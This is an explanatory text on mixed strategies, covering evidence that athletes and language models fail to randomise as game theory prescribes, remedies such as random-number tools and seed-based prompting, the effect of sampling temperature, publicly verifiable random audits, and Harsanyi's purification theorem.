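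Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test on nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely, and women's matched somewhat less closely. An earlier version, *Nash at Wimbledon*, reported that higher-ranked players came closer to the theory, but that both men and women switched too often. Some of this switching may be sensible, because if muscle memory from the last two serves affects how well a player hits the next one, the best mixture depends on those serves.

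In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) found clearer mistakes in more than three million baseball pitches and 130,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often.

Equal success rates are also weak evidence about a player's own mixture. When the attacker plays its best mixture, the guard succeeds equally often at both sites, no matter how often it chooses each one, so equal rates show only that the attacker is mixing correctly. To check the guard, a designer should look at how often it chooses each site and whether its choices follow a pattern.

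### Language models told to mix

A language model can fail to play a mixture even though it chooses its words by random sampling. When Foster told six models to choose an option with probability 75% and let them reason first, all six chose it every time, so any of them playing the guard would always stay at site 1.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models jump between extremes much as an argmax does. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise, models answered "0" nearly every time, and the answers flipped once the requested probability passed 50%. In a more realistic problem, where models had to assign a stretch of genetic code to one of two genes, all five models worked out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time but almost never gave that answer.

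Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could sample from a distribution it could describe. The model correctly described a 70–30 split in a single reply, but when asked 200 separate times to draw one answer from that split, it gave the more likely answer every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of replies.

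The training that reduces the variety of a model's answers also seems to make this problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability models put on the wrong answers, across five target mixtures. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average was 24% before it learned to follow instructions, and rose to 32%, 41% and then 44% over three further stages of training. In another family of models, further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

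West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how badly language models do at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows their probabilities. A player who chose evenly at random would break even. Before instruction training, the largest version of Llama 3.1 they tested lost 15 more rounds than it won in every 100. After Meta's instruction training, it lost 50 more than it won.

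Models also have trouble choosing the right mixture. When Foster gave six of them Goeree and Holt's game, they took the action with the largest prize 95% to 99.7% of the time, much like the people in the original experiment. In many of the replies that Foster read in full, the model computed the correct mixture and then argued for a single action. One model said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but still argued for one action "since I have to pick one".

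Showing a model its past choices improves the frequencies but creates patterns. When Foster asked for a fair coin toss and showed the models their earlier tosses, five of the six came close to an even split by switching on 80% to 99% of turns. An opponent who always bet on a switch would be right at least four times in five. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-toss sequences had exactly five heads and five tails, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

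### Random numbers and prompts

The simplest remedy is a random number generator. Foster gave the models an optional tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. With the tool, their shares for the 75% target ranged from 68% to 76%, which is about what chance would produce in samples of that size.

The tool was less reliable in Goeree and Holt's game, where the models had to choose the mixture themselves. The table shows the gain of an opponent fitted to each model's choices, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. The last column shows how often each model used the tool when one prize was larger than the others.

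| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 4 rarely used the tool when it mattered. Nemotron used it nearly every time but often drew from the wrong mixture. Foster therefore recommends giving a model both the probabilities and the tool when the right mixture is known. Having ordinary code draw the action, with the model then carrying it out, is safer still.

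Two prompting methods help without such a tool. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes one, in which the model writes a random-looking string and then calculates its choice from it. For example, the guard could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by 4, and go to site 2 only if there is no remainder. The string "qZ7" has codes 113, 90 and 55, which add up to 258 and leave a remainder of 2, so the guard goes to site 1. A longer string helps because small biases in the individual characters tend to cancel out. With this method, two reasoning models came close to the accuracy of a random number generator, and a model roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and some models use only the first character, which brings the bias back.

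*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model a proposed answer and asks whether to accept it. Suppose the model should choose site 1 with 75% probability. A fair coin toss proposes one of the two sites. The model should always accept site 1 and accept site 2 a third of the time, and the coin is tossed again after each rejection. Across 101 target probabilities, this method reduced Llama 3.1's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6. Step-by-step reasoning alone did not reliably help.

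### What temperature zero does to a mixture

Even a correctly trained mixture can disappear when a developer deploys it. Language models have a temperature setting that changes the probabilities before each draw, by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, and temperature 0 always picks the likeliest token. If a trained guard names a site with a single token, the results are:

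| Temperature | Nights at site 1 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.10 |

Developers often choose temperature 0 for repeatable answers, but here it makes the policy deterministic again. Settings that discard unlikely tokens can do the same. If the developer keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability, site 1 is the only option left. The designer should therefore run all three checks with the deployed agent's settings.

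Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make a model randomise again once it has stopped. Jang and colleagues found gaps between the two most likely tokens so large that recovering a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum available was 2.

### Explaining and repeating a random decision

A contractor may ask why the auditor picked one job and skipped an identical job next door. The auditor can defend the 21% rate and show that the draw was fair, but has no reason specific to that job. This may be acceptable for an audit, which is a small burden on an honest contractor. It is harder to accept when the draw decides the outcome. Under the lender's wide band, two applicants with a score of 600 each have a 50% chance of a loan, and one may get it while the other doesn't. Where possible, it is better to randomise which cases get checked than the verdicts.

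A lottery treats like cases alike before the draw, since each has the same chance, but a single result can't show whether the draw was honest. An official could audit a rival and claim the computer selected them, or repeat the draw until it left out a friend. Randomness also makes faults harder to investigate, because an engineer who reruns the program may get a different choice and never see the error.

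A secret seed can solve much of this. A seed is the starting value of a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same draws. The city could use one as follows:

1. Before the month begins, the city picks a long random seed and keeps it secret. It publishes the seed's hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the seed but practically impossible to reverse.
2. For each job, a program combines the seed with a job number that nobody can change later, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The city audits the job if the number is below 0.21.
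3. At the end of the month, the city publishes the seed. Anyone can check it against the hash, repeat every draw and compare the results with the audits that took place.

The contractors can't predict the audits during the month, but every decision can be reproduced afterwards. Foster used a simpler version in the language model experiments, calculating each random number from a hidden master seed and the decision's identifier. A later check replayed every draw and confirmed that the recorded choice was the model's final answer.

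The city could still cheat by trying many seeds before it publishes a hash. To prevent this, the program can also use a number that the city doesn't control, such as the result of a public lottery held after the hash is published. A leaked seed would reveal every audit for the rest of the month, so the city should change it often. Replaying the draws shows only that the city followed its stated rate, which may be wrong.

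### Deterministic rules that look random

A policy can also be unpredictable to others without randomising. The economist John Harsanyi proved in his 1973 purification theorem that, in nearly all games with finitely many actions, a mixed equilibrium is the limit of situations in which each player follows a deterministic rule based on a little private information.

Suppose the weather and the journey make guarding site 1 slightly cheaper on some nights and more expensive on others. The difference is equally likely to be anything from −$100 to +$100, varies independently from night to night, and only the guard knows it. The attacker has a similar private reason to prefer or avoid site 1, also worth up to $100 either way. In equilibrium, the guard goes to site 1 unless the extra cost exceeds $52, and the attacker goes there only if the extra gain exceeds $47.

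Neither the guard nor the attacker chooses at random, but to anyone who doesn't know their private amounts, the guard is at site 1 with probability 76.2% and the attacker goes there with probability 26.3%. At that rate of attack, guarding site 1 saves an average of $52 more than guarding site 2 (4 × 0.263 − 1 = 0.052, in thousands of dollars), which is why the guard's cutoff is $52. If the private amounts shrink to at most $10 either way, the probabilities become 75.1% and 25.1%. As the amounts approach zero, the probabilities approach the original mixtures of 75% and 25%.

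With private costs, the options almost never tie, so on nearly every night the guard has a reason to prefer one site. This also explains why anyone would mix when the options would otherwise tie.

An auditor could use the same idea by choosing jobs based on confidential tips and suppliers' records, and could explain each audit afterwards. But this protects the city only if contractors can't see or guess the information. If the guard's rule depends on the weather, for example, the attacker can check the weather and predict what the guard will do. A language model at temperature 0 may also seem random to outsiders because its answer changes with the wording of the prompt, but this doesn't protect against users who can reword the prompt.

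Private information can also make the chances of an audit unequal. If most tips concern small firms, small firms will face more audits than large ones with the same record. The city could audit every job with a credible tip and use the seed to draw from the rest at a rate above the 20% needed to deter cheating.
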